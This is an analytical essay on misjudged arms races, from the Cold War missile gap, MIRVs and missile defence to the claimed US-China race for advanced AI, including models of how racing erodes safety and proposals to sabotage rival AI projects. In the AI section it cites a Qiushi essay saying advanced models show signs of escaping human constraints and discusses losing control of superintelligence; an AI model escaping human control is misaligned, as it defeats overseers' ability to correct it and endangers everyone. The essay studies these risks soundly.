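By then the United States had about forty ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four. After Sputnik it had started or sped up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union, and it did not stop when the gap disappeared. By 1966 it had more than 800 Minuteman ICBMs and about 650 Polaris missiles for submarines. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), a draft CIA talking paper, maintained that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it, and blamed the impression that Soviet advances had made on everyone from analysts to the public. The CIA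 was defending its own record, but Sputnik would have frightened Americans whatever the estimates were.

Khrushchev's bluff left the Soviet Union facing a larger American force. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, exposed it on 21 October 1961 by announcing that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to both the Soviet test of the largest bomb in history nine days later and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The link to the bomb test is doubtful, because Khrushchev had already announced the test on 17 October. It is more plausible that the speech contributed to the Cuban crisis, because the Soviet Union had many medium-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba, which offered a quick way to make up for its shortage of ICBMs.

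### The build-up that Americans underestimated

After greatly overestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, American officials began to underestimate the number. In *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter examined 51 forecasts that two defence secretaries had given Congress in the years after the missile gap. The Soviet Union eventually deployed more than the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases, and more than the top in 42. The actual increase in missiles averaged at least double what the secretaries had expected.

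Officials made similar forecasts about the same few programmes year after year, so the 51 mistakes are not independent. The officials may also have been overcorrecting for the missile gap, just as analysts who had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 later overestimated it. Still, the pattern is strong enough to refute the idea, popular when Wohlstetter wrote, that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces.

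Wohlstetter also denied that overestimating a rival must lead to overreaction. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected Soviet missile forces to grow and gave this as a reason against building a thick missile defence for American cities. In the 1950s, by contrast, a low estimate of the missile threat had encouraged heavy spending. The United States built enormous defences against bombers partly because influential early studies assumed that it would not face ICBMs until the late 1960s. In the model's terms, *k* is not constant, because governments respond to a threat when they think a response will be worth the cost.

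Wohlstetter was not a neutral observer, since Belfield counts him among the brilliant strategists who had been wrong about the missile gap. But the Soviet build-up was real, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers finished or under construction, against 1,054 American ones. Nobody can say how many of these were a response to the American build-up a decade earlier. Soviet leaders had strong reason to catch up after being caught bluffing, but they might have wanted a large force anyway.

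### Tallinn and multiple warheads

In July 1964 an American satellite photographed new missile sites under construction near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and at Cherepovets, north of Moscow. Manteuffel describes in *An enigma behind the curtain* how Americans came to suspect that the sites were meant for missile defence. The sites had no weapons or radars yet. In November the Defense Department decided to develop missiles with separately targeted warheads, known as MIRVs. A few weeks later the intelligence agencies wrote that it was still too early to judge the sites' purpose.

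MIRVs appealed to planners because they would work even if the Soviet defences turned out to be excellent. A good radar might distinguish decoys from warheads, but each interceptor can destroy only one warhead. If 100 interceptors protect Moscow and the attacker sends 150 warheads, at least 50 get through. The system the Soviet Union actually built around Moscow had only 64 launchers and was easy to overwhelm. But the Tallinn system eventually spread to more than 100 sites with 18 to 30 launchers each. If its missiles could stop warheads at all, the United States would have to overwhelm at least 1,800 launchers.

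The Soviet S-200 was a long-range anti-aircraft missile that could not shoot down ballistic missiles. In 1966 CIA analysts thought they saw a version without wings, which suggested that it flew above the atmosphere, but a year later they realised that a shadow had misled them. They also found no storage for nuclear warheads at the S-200 sites, and most analysts thought an interceptor would need a nuclear warhead to destroy a ballistic missile.

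The armed services drew different conclusions from the same photographs. In 1967 the head of Air Force intelligence believed that the system could defend large areas against missiles, the Army thought that some sites could do so with help from other radars, and the Navy thought its ability to do so was negligible. An unsigned CIA memorandum pointed out that the Air Force's missiles would have to get past the defences, while the sites did not cover the waters where the Navy's submarines operated. The Air Force therefore had good professional reasons to worry, as well as a budget to defend. The last formal dissent disappeared in 1971, a year after the first MIRVed missile, Minuteman III, entered service. That missile cost about $12 billion to acquire, compared with a total defence budget of $51 billion in 1965.

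Soviet designers may have built their defences to stop the B-70, a fast, high-flying bomber that the United States had cancelled years earlier, before it entered service. If so, the United States bought warheads to overwhelm Soviet missile defences that did not exist.

MIRVs had other supporters, which complicates this case. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, telling Congress that the idea arose in 1961 and 1962, when planners found they had more targets than missiles. According to the physicist Richard Garwin, McNamara wanted MIRVs in case the Soviet Union built missile defences, while the military simply wanted more warheads. MIRVs also helped McNamara resist generals who were asking for more missiles and an American missile defence.

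The Tallinn sites therefore sped up MIRVs and helped to justify them, but the United States might well have built MIRVs anyway, and it kept them after that justification had gone. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a government memorandum from 1969, records the view that American forces, built or planned, could already overwhelm far larger defences than the agencies by then expected. The United States went on deploying MIRVs after the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited both countries' defences.

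The Soviet Union put MIRVs on its ICBMs in 1975 and on its submarine missiles in 1978. It might have done this without the American example, but its MIRVed ICBMs created a real danger for the United States because a few of them could threaten many American silos.

### A secret programme built on a false belief

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. At least partly for this reason, according to Belfield, the Soviet Union violated the treaty and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

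It is hard to know how much this belief mattered. Belfield notes that many Soviet officials and institutions had a stake in the programme's growth, so a belief in American cheating would have suited them. Nixon had told the truth in public, but his statements, like Iraq's later denials, did not convince a government that expected deception.

Western governments then underestimated what the Soviet Union was doing. They suspected a violation after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but they learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989. Satellites had settled the missile gap because ICBM sites are distinctive, whereas a plant that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. Anyone who distrusted alarming claims about Soviet weapons because of the missile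 gap would have been badly wrong about the biological weapons programme.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

When President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, Soviet leaders accused the United States of wanting to strike first and then stop the weakened Soviet retaliation. American intelligence agencies reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences. They thought the defences would perform poorly against a full American attack but would have considerable value against the American forces that survived a Soviet first strike.

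Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* traces the Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative through the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. Soviet experts were sceptical early on. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry nevertheless saw an opportunity, and in July 1985 it won approval for two huge packages of research, one on ground-based missile defences and the other on space weapons. Many of the projects dated from the 1970s, and grouping them as a reply to the Americans probably made them easier to fund.

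One of these projects was Skif, a spacecraft meant to carry a laser for attacking satellites. Its makers rushed a test model into space in May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was seeking an arms agreement, and officials had cancelled most of the experiments on board because they looked like weapons tests.

Soviet planners turned to cheaper countermeasures. They studied missiles whose engines would burn out sooner, missiles that would spin to spread the heat of a laser, better decoys, and weapons to destroy the American satellites. One proposal would have given the heavy SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so the defence would face eight targets early in flight instead of one. The Soviet Union did not deploy these changes to its missiles, but Podvig argues that the plans gave its leaders the confidence to stop insisting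 on limits to the American programme and negotiate reductions.

Some of Reagan's admirers believe that the programme helped win the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with an arms race it could not afford. The Kataev papers give this little support. The most expensive Soviet projects began before Reagan's proposal, and most of the others were never built. Podvig concludes that the American programme made arms control harder and strengthened the Soviet officials who benefited from confrontation. Because Kataev worked on the defence industry, his papers are better evidence about weapons projects and budgets than about what Gorbachev privately feared.

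The United States never deployed the space-based defences, but Soviet fear of them helped to produce Avangard, an intercontinental hypersonic glider that many Americans now see as a threat. The Soviet Union designed an earlier gliding warhead, Albatros, to evade the defences. It flew twice in 1990 and again in 2004, when Russia presented it as an answer to newer American defences. Albatros led to Avangard, which Russia put into service in 2019.

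### Missile defence since 2002

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed protection from countries such as North Korea. It has since placed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles in Alaska and California. Russia could easily overwhelm them. New START, the last treaty to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, allowed Russia 1,550 deployed warheads. If Russia fired them all and every interceptor destroyed one, more than 1,500 would still get through.

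In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons as a response to American missile defence. Along with Avangard and the Kinzhal, they included Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with almost unlimited range, intended to fly around defences, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. Russia announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025. Putin's explanation deserves some suspicion, since Soviet designers had also relabelled old projects as answers to Reagan's missile defence programme. Both weapons bring prestige and work for the companies that build them, and Russia could defeat the 44 American interceptors without either.

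Russian planners may, however, be preparing for the defences of 2040. Suppose they want to be sure that 100 warheads would get through. They need 125 warheads to survive an American first strike if the defence stops 20 percent, but 1,000 if they fear it will stop 90 percent. If they keep 1,000 and the defence stops only 20 percent, 800 would reach their targets. A missile defence that barely works could therefore leave the country that built it facing a more destructive attack than before.

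This problem became more serious in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China, with some of the interceptors in space. In May Trump said that the project, by then called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be working in about three years. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles from a country like North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. In a joint statement, Russia and China called the project deeply destabilising. New START expired in February 2026, which removed the last treaty limit on the number of warheads Russia could deploy in response.

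China has more reason than Russia to worry about missile defence because it has fewer warheads. The Pentagon estimated that China's stock of warheads grew from a little over 200 in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and China has also built about 300 new missile silos. Golden Dome cannot have caused this build-up, which began years earlier. Possible causes include existing American missile defences, but also American conventional weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles on the ground, and China's wish for the status of a great nuclear power.

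### Was racing a mistake?

Belfield uses the German bomb and the missile gap to warn mainly those who might one day call for a race to build advanced AI. In both cases, brilliant and well-meaning experts believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy that had actually decided not to race. Their sincerity is hard to doubt. Daniel Ellsberg, who analysed nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s, turned down a generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect it.

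Belfield argues that the two programmes mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. The Manhattan Project may have brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade, since the United States would have found it hard to justify such spending in peacetime, and the Soviet Union relied on stolen American secrets to catch up so fast. The missile gap may have brought the stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. If the bomb had arrived only after Stalin's death in 1953, the chances of international control might have been better. These are guesses, and a later bomb might also have arrived during another crisis.

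Belfield advises experts to confirm that a rival is racing before calling for a race, and to be wary of secrecy. When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, officials pressed him to keep his reason quiet. In 1961 the government classified the estimate that disproved the missile gap above top secret, so few of the people who had acted on the old figures could learn that those figures were wrong.

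Christian Ruhl, who studies catastrophic risks, replied in a comment on Belfield's essay that this argument relies too much on hindsight. People who are very uncertain about an enemy should consider what would happen if their worst fears were correct, and in 1942 that meant Hitler with the only atomic bomb. If that outcome would have been 50 times as bad as building a bomb needlessly, it made sense to build one if the chance of a serious German programme was above about 2 percent. In 1942 a reasonable person would have put the chance much higher. Joshua Rovner, another of Houghton's reviewers, similarly judges that a false alarm during the Second World War did little harm compared with missing a real German bomb, but warns that this is not always so. If a country builds missiles in peacetime and its rival builds more in return, the harm goes beyond the money spent.

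Belfield largely accepted Ruhl's point about the early decisions. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) repeats the warning but grants that the scientists were "surely right" to call for a bomb programme in 1942. Another reader objected that two chosen cases cannot show whether governments usually overestimate their rivals, and Belfield agreed that the essay did not try to show this.

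Ruhl's argument does not justify continuing a build-up after the evidence has changed. By late 1944, the chance of a German bomb was arguably below even the 2 percent threshold, and by September 1961, American officials knew that they were far ahead in missiles. Belfield pointed out in reply to Ruhl that the build-up continued both times after accurate information arrived.

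## The belief in a race for advanced AI

In 2022 Belfield warned people who might one day call for a race to build advanced AI, and such calls soon followed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at most intellectual work. The Trump administration titled its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. President Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

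People who talk about this race usually combine three claims:

- the United States and China compete in AI
- both are sprinting towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human
- whoever builds it first will gain lasting dominance

Someone can accept that the two countries compete and reject the rest, but the word "race" makes this easy to miss.

### How close the competition is

Americans have both overestimated and underestimated Chinese AI. In a debate in November 2019, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". He cited China's access to data and its spending on research, according to *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019). In 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the contest was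 already over. A year later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies hurried to catch up.

By 2024 many Americans had become too confident. That May Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the best American models then on sale. Investors were so surprised that the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. *Artificially incautious* describes DeepSeek's models as matching American ones "for a fraction of the cost", but the cost that most people quoted, $5.6 million, covered only the final training run of the model underlying R1 and left out the research and earlier experiments. As a result, many Americans were partly overrating DeepSeek by February, after underrating it in December.

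Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once 12 to 14 months, had shrunk to two or three. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks in early December 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated a wider gap in hacking ability, of six to seven months. All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and outsiders do not know what Chinese companies are holding back.

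The United States has a much larger lead in investment. Stanford University's AI Index put American private investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024 and China's at $9 billion, though these figures leave out Chinese state funding. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* also finds an American lead overall, but warns that people can pick statistics to support almost any story.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. The Wire China reports that the Biden administration did this partly to secure a lead in AGI. Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* reports that President Trump later approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee. Chinese models caught up while the restrictions were growing. This does not prove the restrictions failed, because Chinese companies might have caught up faster with more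 chips.

Americans and Chinese also disagree about how China narrowed the gap. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Kimi's maker, Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

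If the American official is right, it will be hard for Chinese companies to overtake the models they learn from, but also for American companies to build a long lead while they sell access to their best models.

### Whether both countries are sprinting

American AI companies openly aim for AGI or superintelligence, but their government acts less consistently. It lets its main rival buy chips that could be used to build superintelligence, which it would be unlikely to do if it were convinced that superintelligence would decide who rules the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models.

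Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the military competition is real but is not an arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition" over which armed forces can put the technology to use. His argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks armies are spending heavily on AI weapons, but it is less relevant to superintelligence, because private companies pay for most of the work on advanced models.

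China's public policy focuses on using AI. In August 2025 its government set a target of more than 70 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2027. Colin Kahl, another former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are following different paths to leadership. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn go further in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), arguing that because the United States is chasing AGI, it is falling behind in the competition that matters, which is over adoption.

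Horowitz and Kahn also thought that the limits of existing AI made superintelligence unlikely in the near future. That was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now, when AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. Their point about adoption still holds, since a country gains little from a highly capable model that its hospitals, factories and armed forces do not use.

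Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, found no evidence in China's public statements or known investments that it was racing to AGI. Some Chinese companies do have that ambition. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay makes it harder to argue that the party regards superintelligence as science fiction. A government that takes the danger seriously might want an agreement, but it might also want to make sure that nobody else builds superintelligence first.

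China could have a secret superintelligence programme that does not appear in the public record, as Western governments learned from the Soviet biological weapons programme. Such a programme would be harder to hide than an anthrax plant, because for now it would need enormous data centres and large numbers of chips that China struggles to buy. The evidence available at the end of 2026 supports the claim that China wants to lead in AI, but not the claim that its government is racing to build superintelligence.

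Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people associated with the United States constructed the story of a Chinese sprint almost entirely by themselves. Many of them have something to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies used the story to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America as saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, writing in Lawfare in 2026, cite lobbyists who argued for a ten-year ban on state AI laws by saying the laws would help China win. These interests are a reason to check the claim, as the Air Force's interest was with the missile gap, though some of the people making it sincerely believe it.

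### What the winner would get

The argument that one country could gain lasting dominance depends on AI taking over AI research, with each AI designing a better one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion". The first country to start one might pull far ahead before anyone could copy it, and could then invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless.

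The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider it likely that AI will speed up technological progress tenfold. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed. That is a large advantage, but the follower could reach the same point three months later. To turn its lead into dominance, the leader would have to design decisive weapons, build them in quantity and use them within those three months, or else use its AI to stop the follower.

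Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country would need to be many steps ahead, not just one. They also doubt that anyone could stay that far ahead, because rivals can steal or distil models. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the highest level would keep out a determined major government. Asia Society points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Even during those years, it did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union.

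Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence is more speculative. James Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing at what it could do might be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies equally to confidence that the winner of the race would dominate.

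Losing the race could have grave consequences even if no country achieved complete dominance. If AI made one country's economy grow five percentage points faster than its rival's, that economy would double in size relative to the rival's in about 14 years. The country could then afford larger armed forces, and it might already have better hacking tools and intelligence analysis. If it were a dictatorship, it could also use AI to watch and control its own people and sell the same tools to other dictatorships. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has warned that if the United States falls behind in AI, it will "fall behind everywhere".

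This case requires only that Chinese companies be close enough to take the lead if American ones slow down, even if China is not racing to superintelligence now. By most measures, they are that close. There is also little sign of an agreement that would make slowing down safe. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes the competition between the two superpowers as a real race limited only by financial and physical constraints.

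Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would also help with safety, because the United States could use part of it to make superintelligence safe. This is a serious argument if the lead is a year, but a three-month lead would leave little time for safety work, and a government that believed losing would be intolerable might refuse to give up any of its lead.

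### How racing encourages risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of what happens when teams can win a race by neglecting safety. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

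Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and neither knows how capable either team is, each has a 50 percent chance of winning when both take full precautions. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins about 55 percent of the time, but a tenth of those wins end in disaster, so its chance of winning without a disaster falls slightly below 50 percent. Neither team gains by taking fewer precautions, so the risk of disaster is zero.

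If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one can calculate how safe it can be and still win. With a lead of 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.3, because the weaker team could then overtake it only by cutting its own safety to zero, which would guarantee a disaster. At that level, the stronger team still has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is 42 percent.

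When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take larger risks. With these numbers, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.9 facing a team at 1.8 would choose a safety level of 0.95, leaving a 5 percent risk. If it knew how close the other team was, it would choose 0.1, leaving a 90 percent risk.

| What the two teams know | Risk of disaster, *e* = 1 | Risk of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
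|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

When teams are not very hostile and capability matters little, the risk can be lower if both teams' capabilities are known than if each team knows only its own. More competitors can increase the risk considerably. With five teams and *e* = 1, the risk is at least 60 percent whatever they know.

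Armstrong and colleagues assume that whatever the teams know is true, but their rule can also be used to work out the effect of exaggerating how close a rival is. When *e* is 1, a team that is ahead by 1 can choose complete safety. If it wrongly believes that it is ahead by only 0.2, it will cut its safety to 0.2 and accept an unnecessary 80 percent risk of disaster. Exaggerating how terrible the rival's victory would be also reduces safety, because it raises *e*.

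The model has only one round and one winner, and in it safety work always slows development. Real companies release new models every few months, and customers may avoid unreliable ones, so some safety work helps a company compete. The results also don't make secrecy a good policy, because governments cannot check that a rival is keeping an agreement unless they know something about its work, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can damage trust. Still, Scharre fears the same kind of corner-cutting, even though he denies that there is an arms race. He fears that armed forces that believe they are in a race will skimp on testing and use unsafe AI.

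### The arguments against racing

Supporters of racing often think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They then lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research, for legislation and for calming international crises. Even if alignment research, which tries to make AI act as its developers intend, succeeded, it would not be enough, since a dictator could misuse an obedient AI and a frightened rival could still start a war. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because lasting dominance is doubtful.

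With the new numbers, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better by racing against one that races. The argument for restraint therefore depends on restraint making the rival less likely to race. If China would certainly race when the United States did, then by these numbers the United States would do better to hold back as long as that cut the chance of a Chinese race to less than two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact values seriously, but the calculation shows why it matters so much whether China is already committed to racing. An American official who wrongly believes that it is will see no benefit in restraint, and may provoke China into racing.

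*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs used to justify a race also make it disastrous. If superintelligence is powerful enough to defeat any army, losing control of it would be catastrophic for the country that built it. A country can gain that much power only if AI improves extremely fast, which would also make the AI hardest to control. And the few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States.

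Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country racing alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the other side has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. The threshold is low because they assume that winning is worth very little, an assumption that supporters of racing reject.

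Another of their examples shows how a rational government could still decide to race. Suppose American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. But if the true chance of a Chinese superintelligence is only 5 percent, they will have accepted a 10 percent risk of catastrophe to avoid a 5 percent risk.

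### Attacking a rival's project

A country that fears losing the race could also try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate. A state might begin with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat alone would persuade every state to hold back.

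The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that it can usually recognise, whereas a state practising MAIM would strike preventively, based on a forecast, before its rival had finished building its AI system. Suppose a state thinks that a rival's dominance would be 20 times as bad as the consequences of attacking, and that an attack has an even chance of working. It should attack once it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the rival is about to succeed. An analyst who overstated a 5 percent chance as 15 percent could therefore lead the state to attack.

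*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the threat also works only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. It cites the sabotage of the German and Iranian nuclear programmes as precedents. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so neither case is much evidence of how China or the United States would respond to sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that works for the American government, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a country loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still push a rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little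 time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits. They also want states to explain what would provoke them, to allow inspections of data centres and to avoid protecting projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify a more basic difficulty. MAIM works only if both sides believe in it. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not expect anyone to attack over it. Its rival might wrongly conclude that a data centre under construction houses the most advanced AI yet, and fire missiles at it. If projects become secure enough to resist hackers, missiles may be the only option left. And as researchers learn to train powerful AI with less computing power, a state watching the largest data centres could miss powerful AI being trained in a smaller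 one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, and inspections would reduce the danger. However, a state can prepare sabotage alone but needs its rival's consent for inspections. It could easily end up with the means to attack but not the information to know when an attack is justified. Schmidt's own emphasis changed within months. He and Selina Xu wrote an article urging people to stop obsessing over AGI, which Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* discusses.

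Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The leader might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is so close that the leader has no time for safety. They also cite a war game in which trailing countries regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

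Players in a war game do not face real nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival were clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If China and the United States believed that chips will decide who dominates the world, they would have another reason to fight over the island.

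## How fear of a disarming strike makes crises more dangerous

A preventive attack on a rival's data centres would be based on a forecast of events months or years away. In a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders may have to judge whether they will be attacked within hours, which includes judging how much the other side fears them.

The economist Thomas Schelling compared this situation to that of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could drive two rational governments into a war that neither wanted.

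### When striking first looks cheaper

Suppose a state would suffer damage *F* in a nuclear war if it struck first and *S* if its rival did, on a scale where no war means 0 damage. *F* is smaller than *S* because a first strike destroys some of the weapons that the rival would otherwise use. A state that strikes suffers *F* for certain. A state that waits, and puts the chance of being attacked at *q*, can expect to suffer *q* × *S*. Striking therefore leads to less expected damage whenever *q* is greater than *F*/*S*. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960).

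If *F* is 80 and *S* is 100, the state should strike only if it is more than 80 percent sure that an attack is coming. Now suppose its leaders come to believe that a new technology would let the rival destroy nearly all their missiles. They would expect a first strike by the rival to leave them almost nothing to retaliate with or to use in bargaining for an end to the war, so they raise *S* to 160. The threshold then falls to 50 percent, even if the technology doesn't work.

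The same belief makes an attack look more likely, because a rival that can disarm its enemy has less to lose from starting a war. The rival also has more to fear. Suppose it thinks that in a bad crisis the frightened leaders have a 10 percent chance of becoming more than 80 percent sure of an attack, and a 40 percent chance of becoming more than 50 percent sure. Once it learns that they will strike when they are more than 50 percent sure, rather than 80, its estimate of the chance that they will strike rises from 10 to 40 percent. The rival can wait if its own threshold is still 80 percent, but if its missiles are vulnerable too and its threshold is 30 percent, it should strike. The frightened leaders can work this out as well. Ellsberg suggested that reciprocal fear matters most when both thresholds are low.

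Even a weapon meant to deter an attack can lower the threshold. Ellsberg considered putting American missiles in Europe on fixed, unprotected launchers. A well-planned Soviet first strike would destroy most of them, so they would hardly raise *F* for the Soviet Union. But they would do a lot of damage if the United States fired first, so they would raise *S*. If *F* went from 80 to 82 and *S* from 100 to 130, the Soviet threshold would fall from 80 to 63 percent. Missiles on submarines, by contrast, would survive a Soviet first strike, which raises *F* and brings the threshold closer to 100 percent.

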